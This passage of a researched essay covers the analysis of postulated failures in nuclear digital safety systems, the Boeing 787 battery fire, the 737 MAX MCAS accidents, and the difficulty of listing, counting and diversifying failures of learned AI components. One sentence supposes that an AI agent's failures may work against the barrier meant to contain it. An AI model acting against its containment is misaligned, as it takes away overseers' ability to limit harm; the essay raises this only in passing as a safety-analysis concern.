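If the plant needs the function once in a thousand years and the other defences fail one time in 2,000, the increase is one in two million per year, and the failure passes. If the plant needs the function once a year, the other defences may fail no more than about one time in a million. Few owners could show that for automatic shutdown unless they already had a good second way to shut down the reactor. The route is most useful for functions that the plant rarely needs or can easily do without.

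A failure below the thresholds needs no measures beyond standard design, verification and validation. Above them, the owner needs a stronger technical justification as the risk increases.

Setting the probability to 1 is like supposing that the thermostat has stuck. The analyst doesn't have to estimate the software's reliability but still needs estimates for everything else, and the software failure can change those too. For example, if new digital alarms fail while the protection system works, the operators may miss something that they have to do by hand. The NRC therefore has the analyst either assume that the operators fail or recalculate how likely they are to fail. The industry wanted to consider only the operator actions meant to compensate for the software failure, but the NRC refused because this could overlook other effects.

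The model may also omit parts that matter, since some risk assessments leave out details of the digital equipment or some of the connections between systems. If a model has no link between the alarms and the operators, setting the probability of alarm failure to 1 will not raise the calculated risk, however much a real alarm failure would raise the actual risk. The propagation premise therefore matters as much in a risk calculation as it did in the aquarium.

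### The dispute over diversity

The industry supports the change but objects to some of the NRC's conditions. In its comments on the draft guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued that assuming a failure probability of 1, on top of pessimistic assumptions about fires, could skew the results. It wanted applicants to be allowed to use justified best estimates instead. The NRC answered that experience with digital common cause failures is too limited to support such estimates. Reviewers may still accept a conservative figure below 1 if the applicant can justify it.

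Zhang and colleagues describe a method for producing such figures for software with little or no test data. It assumes that software failures come from human errors during development and estimates how likely those errors are. They present the result as a rough estimate, which may be enough to compare two designs early on but is weak support for leaving out a backup.

The industry makes its fuller case in NEI 20-07, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), a draft written after the Commission's decision. NEI argues that diverse systems address only some sources of common cause failure, make the plant more complex, cost money to run and maintain, and take resources from more important work. It wants owners to use diversity only where an engineering analysis supports it.

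Much of this is right. Two programs that different teams write from the same faulty specification can both be wrong in the same way, and the NRC itself lists identical requirements as a source of vulnerability. A second system can also start equipment when it should not. The institute's statistical evidence is less convincing. To support decisions based on risk, the institute cites a tenfold fall in the average calculated frequency of core damage at American plants between 1992 and 2020. This fall is not evidence that a particular plant can do without a diverse backup, because it reflects every kind of improvement in that period and comes from risk models, some of which may not represent digital failures in any detail.

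In place of automatic diversity, NEI proposed a hazard analysis called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, such as damage to the core, and looks for commands that could lead to them. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The system does not give it when the plant needs it.
2. The system gives it when the plant does not need it.
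3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It lasts too long or stops too soon.

The analyst then works out how each unsafe command might arise and chooses measures against it. Under the 2021 draft, the analyst decides how effective these must be by assuming in the risk model that the whole digital system fails and calculating how much the risk rises. The measures are then scored for effectiveness, and the scores must match the risk reduction the plant needs. If the calculated increase is too large, the owner has to change the design. The owner may use diversity or any other measure that is effective enough.

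The four headings cover a lot, and they usefully describe what the system does to the plant. But the analyst still has to find the causes, because the measures are aimed at them. A diverse backup, like the cut-out in the aquarium, works whatever the cause, as long as it does not share the defect.

The NRC and the institute therefore disagreed over how complete the hazard analysis has to be. An early draft of Revision 9 called for independent confirmation that the analysis was "correct and complete". The institute thought this was stricter than the reasonable assurance that regulators accept elsewhere, and proposed that analysts consider a sufficient range of hazards. The NRC replied that defence in depth and diversity are necessary because nobody can ensure that a design is free of common cause failures. An owner who reduces defence in depth or diversity has to offer something else, such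 as confidence that the design is complete and correct. The final text drops the word "independently" and requires the owner to show that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete".

The NRC's argument is stronger, though its compromise leaves reviewers to decide what "sufficiently" means. In a comparison that Zhang and colleagues cite, FMEA found more component hazards and STPA found more software hazards. Each method missed hazards that the other found, and even together they might not find them all. The more an owner relies on such an analysis to justify leaving out a backup, the more it matters whether the analysis covers all the hazards.

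Regulators in other countries are working on a common approach through the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Garcia, who leads this work, describes a framework drawn from it in *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*. Where common cause failure due to systematic faults must be prevented or mitigated, the framework makes diversity "the primary means" of doing so. But it also allows an assessment to show that the failure is not risk significant, leaves each country to choose its methods, and is not legally binding. The main practical difference from the American policy, in which diversity is one option among several, is that a regulator who follows the framework would expect diversity once the assessment has shown a need for protection, whereas an American owner could still argue for another option.

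The framework also covers causes outside the NRC's definition, which is limited to latent design defects. Garcia includes cyber attacks, faulty maintenance and the loss of shared ventilation, which could overheat every channel at once. He also shows how the constancy premise can fail. A manufacturer revises a device and puts software in it for the first time, but keeps the same model number. A plant that orders a replacement then gets a device that can fail in a new way, much as the aquarium owner did with her 200-watt heater.

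### Limerick

The largest American test so far is at Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant with two boiling water reactors. The project costs $167 million (Nuclear Engineering International, *Limerick digital modernisation approved*). Limerick is the first operating plant the NRC has authorised to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one (World Nuclear News, *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*).

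Combining the systems makes the postulated failure larger, because a defect that might have disabled only one function on separate equipment may now disable several. The analyst has to show that the plant can cope with losing all of them. Constellation, the plant's owner, sent the NRC an analysis of this kind, called a coping analysis, in February 2022. It added a supplement in March and met NRC staff to discuss the analysis in July.

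The NRC accepted the full application for review in December 2022. Just over three years later, the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) changed the licences of both reactors. Federal rules require the plant to keep a second system for stopping the nuclear reaction, independent of the protection system, so the plant does not depend on the new software alone. Constellation also applied before the Commission's decision of May 2023, so the approval is a weak guide to how the NRC will treat an owner who wants to leave out a diverse automatic backup.

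The terms may change before many owners try to meet them. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to finish revising its regulations and guidance by November 2026. Revision 9 is guidance for reviewers, so applicants may already propose other ways to meet the regulations. The requirement to assess common cause failures comes from the Commission's policy, which the Commission relaxed in 2023 and could relax again.

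## Boeing 787 batteries and the 737 MAX: analyses that missed the failure

Aircraft manufacturers analyse postulated failures much as nuclear owners do, following the FAA circular described at the start. On two Boeing aircraft, a failure that the engineers had considered later happened in service and did more harm than their analysis allowed for. The failure was a short circuit inside a battery cell on the 787 and an automatic function that wrongly pushed the nose down on the 737 MAX.

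### The 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A mechanic opened the rear electronics bay and found flames at the battery of the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that supplies power on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the fire. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), one of the battery's eight cells shorted internally and went into thermal runaway, in which a cell's heat drives reactions that produce more heat. The other seven cells then went into thermal runaway too. No passengers were aboard, and one firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, another battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

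The FAA noted in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to thermal runaway than older types, and in 2007 it set nine special conditions for using them on the 787. One required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. Boeing's 2009 safety assessment considered an internal short circuit, so the coverage premise held. The assessment concluded that the shorted cell would get hot and vent smoke, that the aircraft's ventilation would handle the smoke, and that the neighbouring cells would not go into runaway.

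This conclusion determined which harm limit applied to the short circuit:

| Hazard | Boeing's class | Highest acceptable rate | Causes that Boeing identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery vents with smoke and fire | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | Overcharging only |
| Battery vents without fire | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | Several, including an internal short circuit |

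To prevent fires, Boeing focused on preventing overcharging. It predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, roughly the limit in the second row. If Boeing had expected every shorted cell to set off the rest and start a fire, the short circuit would have belonged in the first row, and the predicted rate would have been a hundred times too high.

### A single nail test

The belief that the failure would not spread was based mainly on one test. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to short-circuit that cell. The cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent.

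GS Yuasa ran this test at the normal temperature of the electronics bay, although the battery's approved maximum was 70 °C. The battery was a preproduction model with a different arrangement of vents. Its metal case was also ungrounded, whereas the case on the aircraft was electrically connected to the airframe. After the two incidents, the Japan Transport Safety Board and the NTSB, which worked with the testing company UL, repeated the experiment under other conditions:

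| Nail test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15 °C | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| NTSB and UL | No | 70 °C | Yes, to every cell |

One trial under each set of conditions is enough to refute the claim that the runaway would not spread, but not to estimate how often it would. The trials also suggest that the 2006 test combined the two conditions in which the battery was least likely to fail.

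Boeing had other results that looked reassuring. During a test in July 2009, engineers accidentally charged a battery too fast, and a single cell vented without affecting the rest. The battery also passed a series of abuse tests, some of them at 70 °C. But none of the abuse tests drove a cell into thermal runaway, so they could not show how a cell in runaway would affect its neighbours. The NTSB also rejected the accidental overcharge as confirmation, because that test was not designed to examine what makes a runaway spread.

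Reviewers had little chance of spotting the gap. Boeing's assessment did not state the assumption that runaway would stay in one cell, or justify it for all operating conditions. The battery's specification had no requirement for how the battery should behave with one cell in runaway, so nothing prompted a test. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf and the FAA's own engineers reviewed the assessment, and none of them caught the problem.

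Boeing was using draft FAA guidance that called for extra conservatism in the analysis or the design when an analyst could not fully justify a critical assumption. An industry guideline, ARP 4754, suggested that one way to do this is to show that the design limits the harm even if the assumption is wrong. For the 787, that would have meant assuming that all eight cells burn.

### Two failures in 52,000 hours

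The predicted rate was wrong too. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of similar design in service, and none had failed. It used this record to estimate a failure rate for the aircraft cells, from which Boeing predicted one venting per 10 million flight hours. When the two batteries failed in January 2013, the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the chance of even one venting in that time was about 1 in 190. The observed rate was about one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction.

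A record of no failures can be good evidence. Suppose that all 14,000 cells had run continuously for two years (the period is invented) without failing. That would be about 245 million cell-hours, enough to make it unlikely that an eight-cell battery in the same use would vent more often than once in 10 million hours. The NTSB accepted that the statistical method was normal industry practice, but objected that nobody had documented how conditions in the industrial equipment compared with those on an aircraft.

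Those conditions could differ a good deal. For example, only the aircraft cells go through repeated changes of altitude. When the NTSB and UL drew the heavy current needed to start the APU, a poor connection heated part of one cell to 157 °C, and the battery's monitoring system did not detect the overheating. Boeing had set the maximum operating temperature at 70 °C, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other models, but these cells began to heat themselves at 62 °C. GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could also leave wrinkles and metal debris inside the cells.

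Any of these might have caused the short circuit in Boston, but the fire destroyed too much of the evidence for investigators to tell. Boeing's safety argument did not depend on the cause, because it already assumed that a short circuit could occur. The argument failed because it also assumed that the failure of one cell would not spread to the others.

### The steel enclosure

The FAA grounded the American 787 fleet and in April 2013 approved a redesign. Boeing changed the charging system to put less stress on the cells and added insulation between them. It also sealed the battery in a stainless-steel enclosure, with a titanium duct leading outside the aircraft. If a cell fails, the pressure bursts a metal disc and the hot gas escapes through the duct. Boeing told investigators that the enclosure would keep any amount of battery overheating from affecting the aircraft, which was more than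 the FAA's special conditions required.

The enclosure is an architectural safeguard, but it still needs analysis to show that it can withstand eight burning cells. This bounding case is much easier to argue from, because engineers no longer have to predict whether heat will spread from one cell to the next. The enclosure has to work even if it does.

In May 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a similar demonstration for new aircraft. Manufacturers would install the battery as on the aircraft, force one cell into runaway under the worst conditions, and show that no hazardous effects escape. In March, a joint FAA and Boeing team had announced that the 787 "was soundly designed" and met its intended safety level. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what happened to the original battery, though it may be fair to the aircraft as a whole.

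### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an existing design. These engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls. Boeing's solution included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

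A false high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS, although the aircraft had two of these sensors. Boeing could rely on one sensor and still follow the FAA circular's guidance on single failures because it rated unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes this rating, which covers failures that reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload and is two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing's rating assumed that the crew would deal with the extra work a bad sensor caused, and it determined how reliable the equipment had to be.

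Boeing rated another MCAS failure condition as "hazardous", one step higher, with a maximum probability of one in 10 million. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, questioned how the assessment met this limit. The assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by a factor of one in a thousand, the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system could therefore fail one time in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The team believed the FAA had intended the factor for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

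### Four seconds to respond

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act at once to relieve the force on the control column, and follow procedures they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance, for the flight controls of all its models.

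The guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The first unwanted movements in the two accidents lasted 9 and 10 seconds. At that rate, the stabiliser would move roughly two and a half degrees in that time.

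The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second assumption. The three seconds allowed for reacting dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. That figure was also written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they were expecting. Manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was shorter than one second. The NRC, by contrast, expects a human-factors evaluation before a nuclear plant owner relies on operators as a backup.

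Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The test team moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the team did not simulate a faulty sensor, which on the real aircraft also set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the column) and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response to unwanted MCAS operation regardless of the cause.

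An analyst can leave out the cause of a failure only if that cause doesn't also affect whatever is supposed to contain the failure. On the 737 MAX, the crew were supposed to contain it, but the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also gave them several other problems to diagnose, so the independence premise failed. The simulator tests showed that pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but not that they could do so while the aircraft was also falsely warning them of a stall.

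### Three crews with the same fault

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, with a different crew, so three crews faced the failure:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several MCAS movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, then off for good | Flew on using the manual trim wheel and landed |
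| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, then switched off the electric trim while the nose was still too heavy | All 157 people on board died |

No crew responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew still contained the failure, so the assumption had some basis, but a defence that works in one case out of three is far too weak for a failure that can destroy the aircraft.

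The Ethiopian crew used the switches that were supposed to stop a runaway stabiliser, but by then recovery was difficult. With the electric trim off, pilots have to turn the stabiliser back by hand, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that the force this takes increases with the aircraft's speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. Judging by the flight data, the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The order of the crew's actions mattered as well as their speed, because it was better to level the aircraft with the electric trim before switching it off. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on the manual wheel, so a test there could have made turning the wheel look easier than it was.

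MCAS also activated again five seconds after the pilots used their electric trim if the sensor still read high. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. On the Lion Air flight, the movement kept stopping and restarting, which may well have been harder to recognise.

Repetition also lets small errors add up. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees of it (an invented figure). After five rounds the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as if the pilot had ignored one complete MCAS movement. An analysis of a single movement would not reveal this.

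### What changed during the design

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later extended MCAS to low speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after deciding in March 2016 to revise MCAS, and the hazard's classification stayed the same. But the international team found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that some documents for the FAA, including the preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension to low speeds. The constancy premise partly failed because the safety case no longer fully described the aircraft.

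To demonstrate that pilots could control an aircraft with a badly set stabiliser, Boeing used an error of 0.6 degrees, which is how far the stabiliser moves in three seconds at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second. MCAS could move it at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 0.8 degrees in the same time.

The certification rules also made it easy to overlook unchanged parts that affected new ones. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and any others that those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were in neither group, but they affected MCAS, so a sensor fault that had been manageable on the older 737 could now move the stabiliser. The regulators therefore recommended that reviews also cover the "areas affecting a change".

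The people who might have questioned the assumptions knew too little about MCAS. Boeing spread its description of the function across several submissions to the FAA. During certification, MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it. The analysis depended on crews recognising the effects of MCAS, even though the manual did not mention it.

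### Before the MAX could fly again

The FAA first tried to improve the crew's response. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered a flight manual revision describing the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructing pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX.

The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) gives separate conclusions on three faults of MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the trim. The redesign dealt with all three. MCAS now compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack goes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. Pilots also had to complete new simulator training. The FAA's *737 Technical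 Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) comes from an independent group of specialists that the agency set up to evaluate the redesign.

Comparing the sensors helps only if they do not fail in the same way. The limit on stabiliser movement is a stronger protection because it holds whatever the sensors read. The pilots still have to fly the aircraft, but the limit gives them more time to work out what is wrong.

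### How often such analyses are wrong

Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with the rules. The staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

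The Joint Authorities Technical Review was also critical, but it compared the crashes with the wider safety record. As of 2019, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Manufacturers had certified many of those aircraft using similar assumptions about pilots. Investigators examined the battery and MCAS analyses closely because those analyses had failed. They don't write such reports about analyses that were right or that no failure ever tested, so these two cases are good evidence of how such analyses go wrong but not of how often they do.

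A good safety record does not show that the failure analyses are correct. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft's safety case contains 200 analyses of postulated failures, and 10 of them are wrong in a way that would lead to a crash if the failure occurred. If each of those 10 failures happens once in 100 million flight hours and the fleet flies a million hours a year, the fleet would average one such crash every ten years, even though one analysis in 20 was wrong. Boeing's two errors were discovered early because the failures happened early, within 52,000 flight hours on the 787 and 17 months after the MAX entered service. A mistake about a rarer failure could go undetected for as long as the aircraft type is in service.

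## Why AI failures are hard to list, count or treat as independent

Boeing's engineers knew that a battery cell could short-circuit and that MCAS could act when it should not, but they misjudged what would happen next. With a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, it may not even be possible to list the ways it can fail. It may also be impossible to measure how often it fails or to find a backup that fails independently of it.

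An analysis can sometimes do without one of these. The aquarium owner never estimated how often thermostats stick, and she didn't need a full list of faults because she used a bounding case. But she did know the worst a stuck thermostat could do.

### Failures without a broken part

A neural network is made of connected units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A small network has thousands of weights and a large language model has billions, and nobody assigns a purpose to any individual weight.

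Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) depends on each part having a specified function. A doorbell switch is meant to make contact, so an analyst can ask what happens if it doesn't. An analyst can change a weight in a neural network from 0.3 to 0.2 and see what happens, but no specification makes 0.3 right and 0.2 wrong. A network can also mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post while every weight is exactly as training left it.

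A failure therefore depends on the input as well as the network. The same network may detect a woman in a red coat at noon and miss her in a black one at dusk, even though nothing has broken. Whether the miss matters depends on the situation. If she is 100 metres away, it may not, because the car will take many more pictures before it reaches her.

Burton describes such failures as a causal chain. For a pedestrian detector, it might run like this:

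1. *Cause.* The training data contain few people in dark clothes at dusk.
2. *Insufficiency.* The trained model is bad at telling dark shapes from dark backgrounds.
3. *Triggering condition.* The camera takes a picture of a woman in a black coat at dusk.
4. *Error.* The model reports an empty road.
5. *Failure.* The checks that follow the model, such as a comparison with radar, do not correct the error, and the car drives on.

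This chain doesn't include broken chips or ordinary programming mistakes, which Burton leaves to existing standards. Engineers can try to break the chain at several points by collecting more pictures taken at dusk, adding a check that flags unfamiliar inputs, or making the car slow down in bad weather. Slowing down doesn't change the model's errors, but it makes more of them harmless.

To list every triggering condition, the analyst would have to go through the inputs. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size in research on reading handwritten digits. Each of its 784 pixels has one of 256 shades, so the number of possible images is

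256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

A reactor protection device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million input combinations, which was already very hard to test exhaustively. A digit reader that takes 784-pixel images with 256 shades of grey has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs. Nearly all of these look like television static and the reader will never receive them, but the list is unmanageable even without them. If each pixel in a single picture of a "7" with no pure black or white can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴, which a person could hardly tell apart.

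The list of possible effects can be much shorter than the list of causes. Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector sorts the errors into wrong classifications, missed pedestrians and detections of pedestrians who are not there, whereas the causes include anything that the training data lack. A digit reader with ten possible answers can misread a given digit in only nine ways, whatever the reason. This suggests that the analyst should assume a wrong output without specifying its cause, much as the NRC does with reactor software.

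Listing failures works best when the possible outputs are few and each can be judged by itself. A component that issues one of five commands every second can issue about 10⁴² different sequences in a minute, and the MCAS accidents showed that a repeated command can do more harm than a single one. The analyst may still be able to work out which sequence is worst. A chatbot that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10⁴⁰⁰ texts, and the harm they do depends on who reads them and what the reader then does. With an AI agent, some failures may work against the barrier meant to contain them.

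### How many trials without a failure

An analyst who cannot list the failures might treat the component as a black box and measure how often it fails. Suppose that it fails with probability p each time it has to act. It then gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below p have to run enough trials that a component with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. If α stands for that 5%:

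(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which for small p gives n ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p

With α at 0.05, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the testers need about three divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

A computer can run 30,000 pictures through a classifier in minutes, once somebody has labelled them. The last row is the limit that applied to a fire in the 787 battery, and testing to that limit would take 34 years even with 10,000 machines running day and night. Testers who plan to accept one failure need more trials, about 47,000 for the middle row.

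In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software with a feasible amount of testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, do not remove the need for excessive testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar view in 1993. Littlewood put it more mildly in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, where he called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

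These researchers were writing about conventional software. The formula is the same for a neural network, but its conditions are harder to meet.

The trial inputs have to resemble those the component will meet in use. Suppose a detector never fails by day and fails once in 1,000 pictures at night. If 1% of the test pictures are night scenes, it fails once in 100,000 tests and will probably pass all 30,000. If 20% of its use is at night, it fails once in 5,000 pictures, twice the rate the testers believe they have ruled out. Burton points out that nobody can perfectly describe how often each input occurs in a setting as complex as road traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

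The trials also have to be independent. Twenty minutes of video at 25 frames a second contains 30,000 pictures, but they may show only one street in one kind of weather.

Estimating a model's failure probability from trials requires that the model not change during the trials or afterwards. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 describes a way to estimate failure probabilities from past operation, but only for exactly the same software. Under this rule, a developer who retrains a model every month would have to restart the estimate from zero each time.

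Finally, failures can be counted only if somebody notices them. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. Dozens of these aircraft were in service after thorough testing. The pilot did not notice because the aircraft coasted until the computers restarted, and engineers found the problem only when a weapons test happened to record enough data. Failures of a learned component can be even easier to miss, since it may be unclear what counts as a failure.

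Even a long, genuine record of operation can be too short to show that failures are rare enough. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this kind. By the formula above, such a record rules out a failure rate higher than about one in 2.9 million cycles. Airlines fly tens of millions of times a year, so they need evidence of a lower rate.

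### Two ways to ask for fewer trials

Kaindl and Kramer hope to get more out of the data by using a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ error rate on the training data + f

The margin f depends on the kind of model, the training data and δ. An engineer could use the bound in the hazard analysis of the whole system, much as they would use the failure rate of a valve. Kaindl and Kramer argue that this could make the safety case for a learned component better than those for conventional software, for which engineers usually don't calculate a failure probability.

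The simplest bound of this type counts the number N of different networks that the training could have produced. For m training examples,

f = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

For a network with 13,000 one-byte weights, a million training examples and δ at 0.05, the margin is 19%, so the network could be wrong that often even if it makes no mistakes on its training data. With a million weights, the margin is 167%, which is no limit. Researchers have found much better bounds, but Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that even the newer ones were orders of magnitude away from measured error rates and were more useful for choosing between models.

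The bounds also assume that the training data and later inputs come from the same source in the same proportions. Safety engineers often add rare and difficult cases to the training data, which can break this assumption. Kaindl and Kramer suggest separate models for separate settings, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city, with a further layer that picks the right one. That layer can also fail, so it would need its own safety argument.

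Bayesian methods start with the analyst's existing belief about the component and update it with each trial. The result can depend heavily on that starting belief. In conservative Bayesian methods, the analyst therefore specifies only a small part of it, and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest.

Suppose that the analyst is 90% confident, before any trials, that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is either exactly one in 100,000, with 90% probability, or only just over one in 10,000, where trials are least likely to expose it. After n trials without a failure:

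odds that the rate is below the limit = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × eᵏ, where k = n × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000)

An analyst who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is ten times better than the target needs about 8,300 trials, instead of 30,000, to reach 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1). An analyst who starts out only 50% confident needs 33,000, and one who starts out 95% confident needs none, because the starting belief is already the conclusion. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, starting out 90% confident reduces the wait from 342,000 years to about 95,000.

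The calculation at least shows how much of the claim rests on belief. For conventional software, an analyst might defend that belief by citing a strict development process and the record of similar programs. For a learned component, it is less clear what would justify being 90% sure.

### Separate versions with the same mistakes

Two components together might provide a level of reliability that one cannot. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million demands, and testers need only 30,000 trials of each. Researchers have directly tested whether software components fail independently.

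The idea of having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the results dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program from the same requirements. Each program had to pass a set of acceptance tests and was then run through a million more. Programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, on his blog about embedded software, quotes the conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

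Nobody had copied anyone else's work. The likeliest explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

Ashmore and colleagues caution that students and hobbyists wrote the programs in the main experiments, and that professionals working to aviation standards might produce different results. Experience in the industry is mixed. While developing the flight controls that led to those of the 777, Boeing found that its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. Diversity did help on the Airbus A320, though against a hardware fault. An air conditioning failure and a batch of substandard parts once disabled both computers of one type, and computers of a different type from another manufacturer took over.

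Experiments cannot establish that two versions fail independently when failures are very rare. To show that the versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run the pair for three billion hours, which is the long test they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

Learned components might seem more promising, since several companies train large language models separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used the published answers from two leaderboards:

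| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average over all pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

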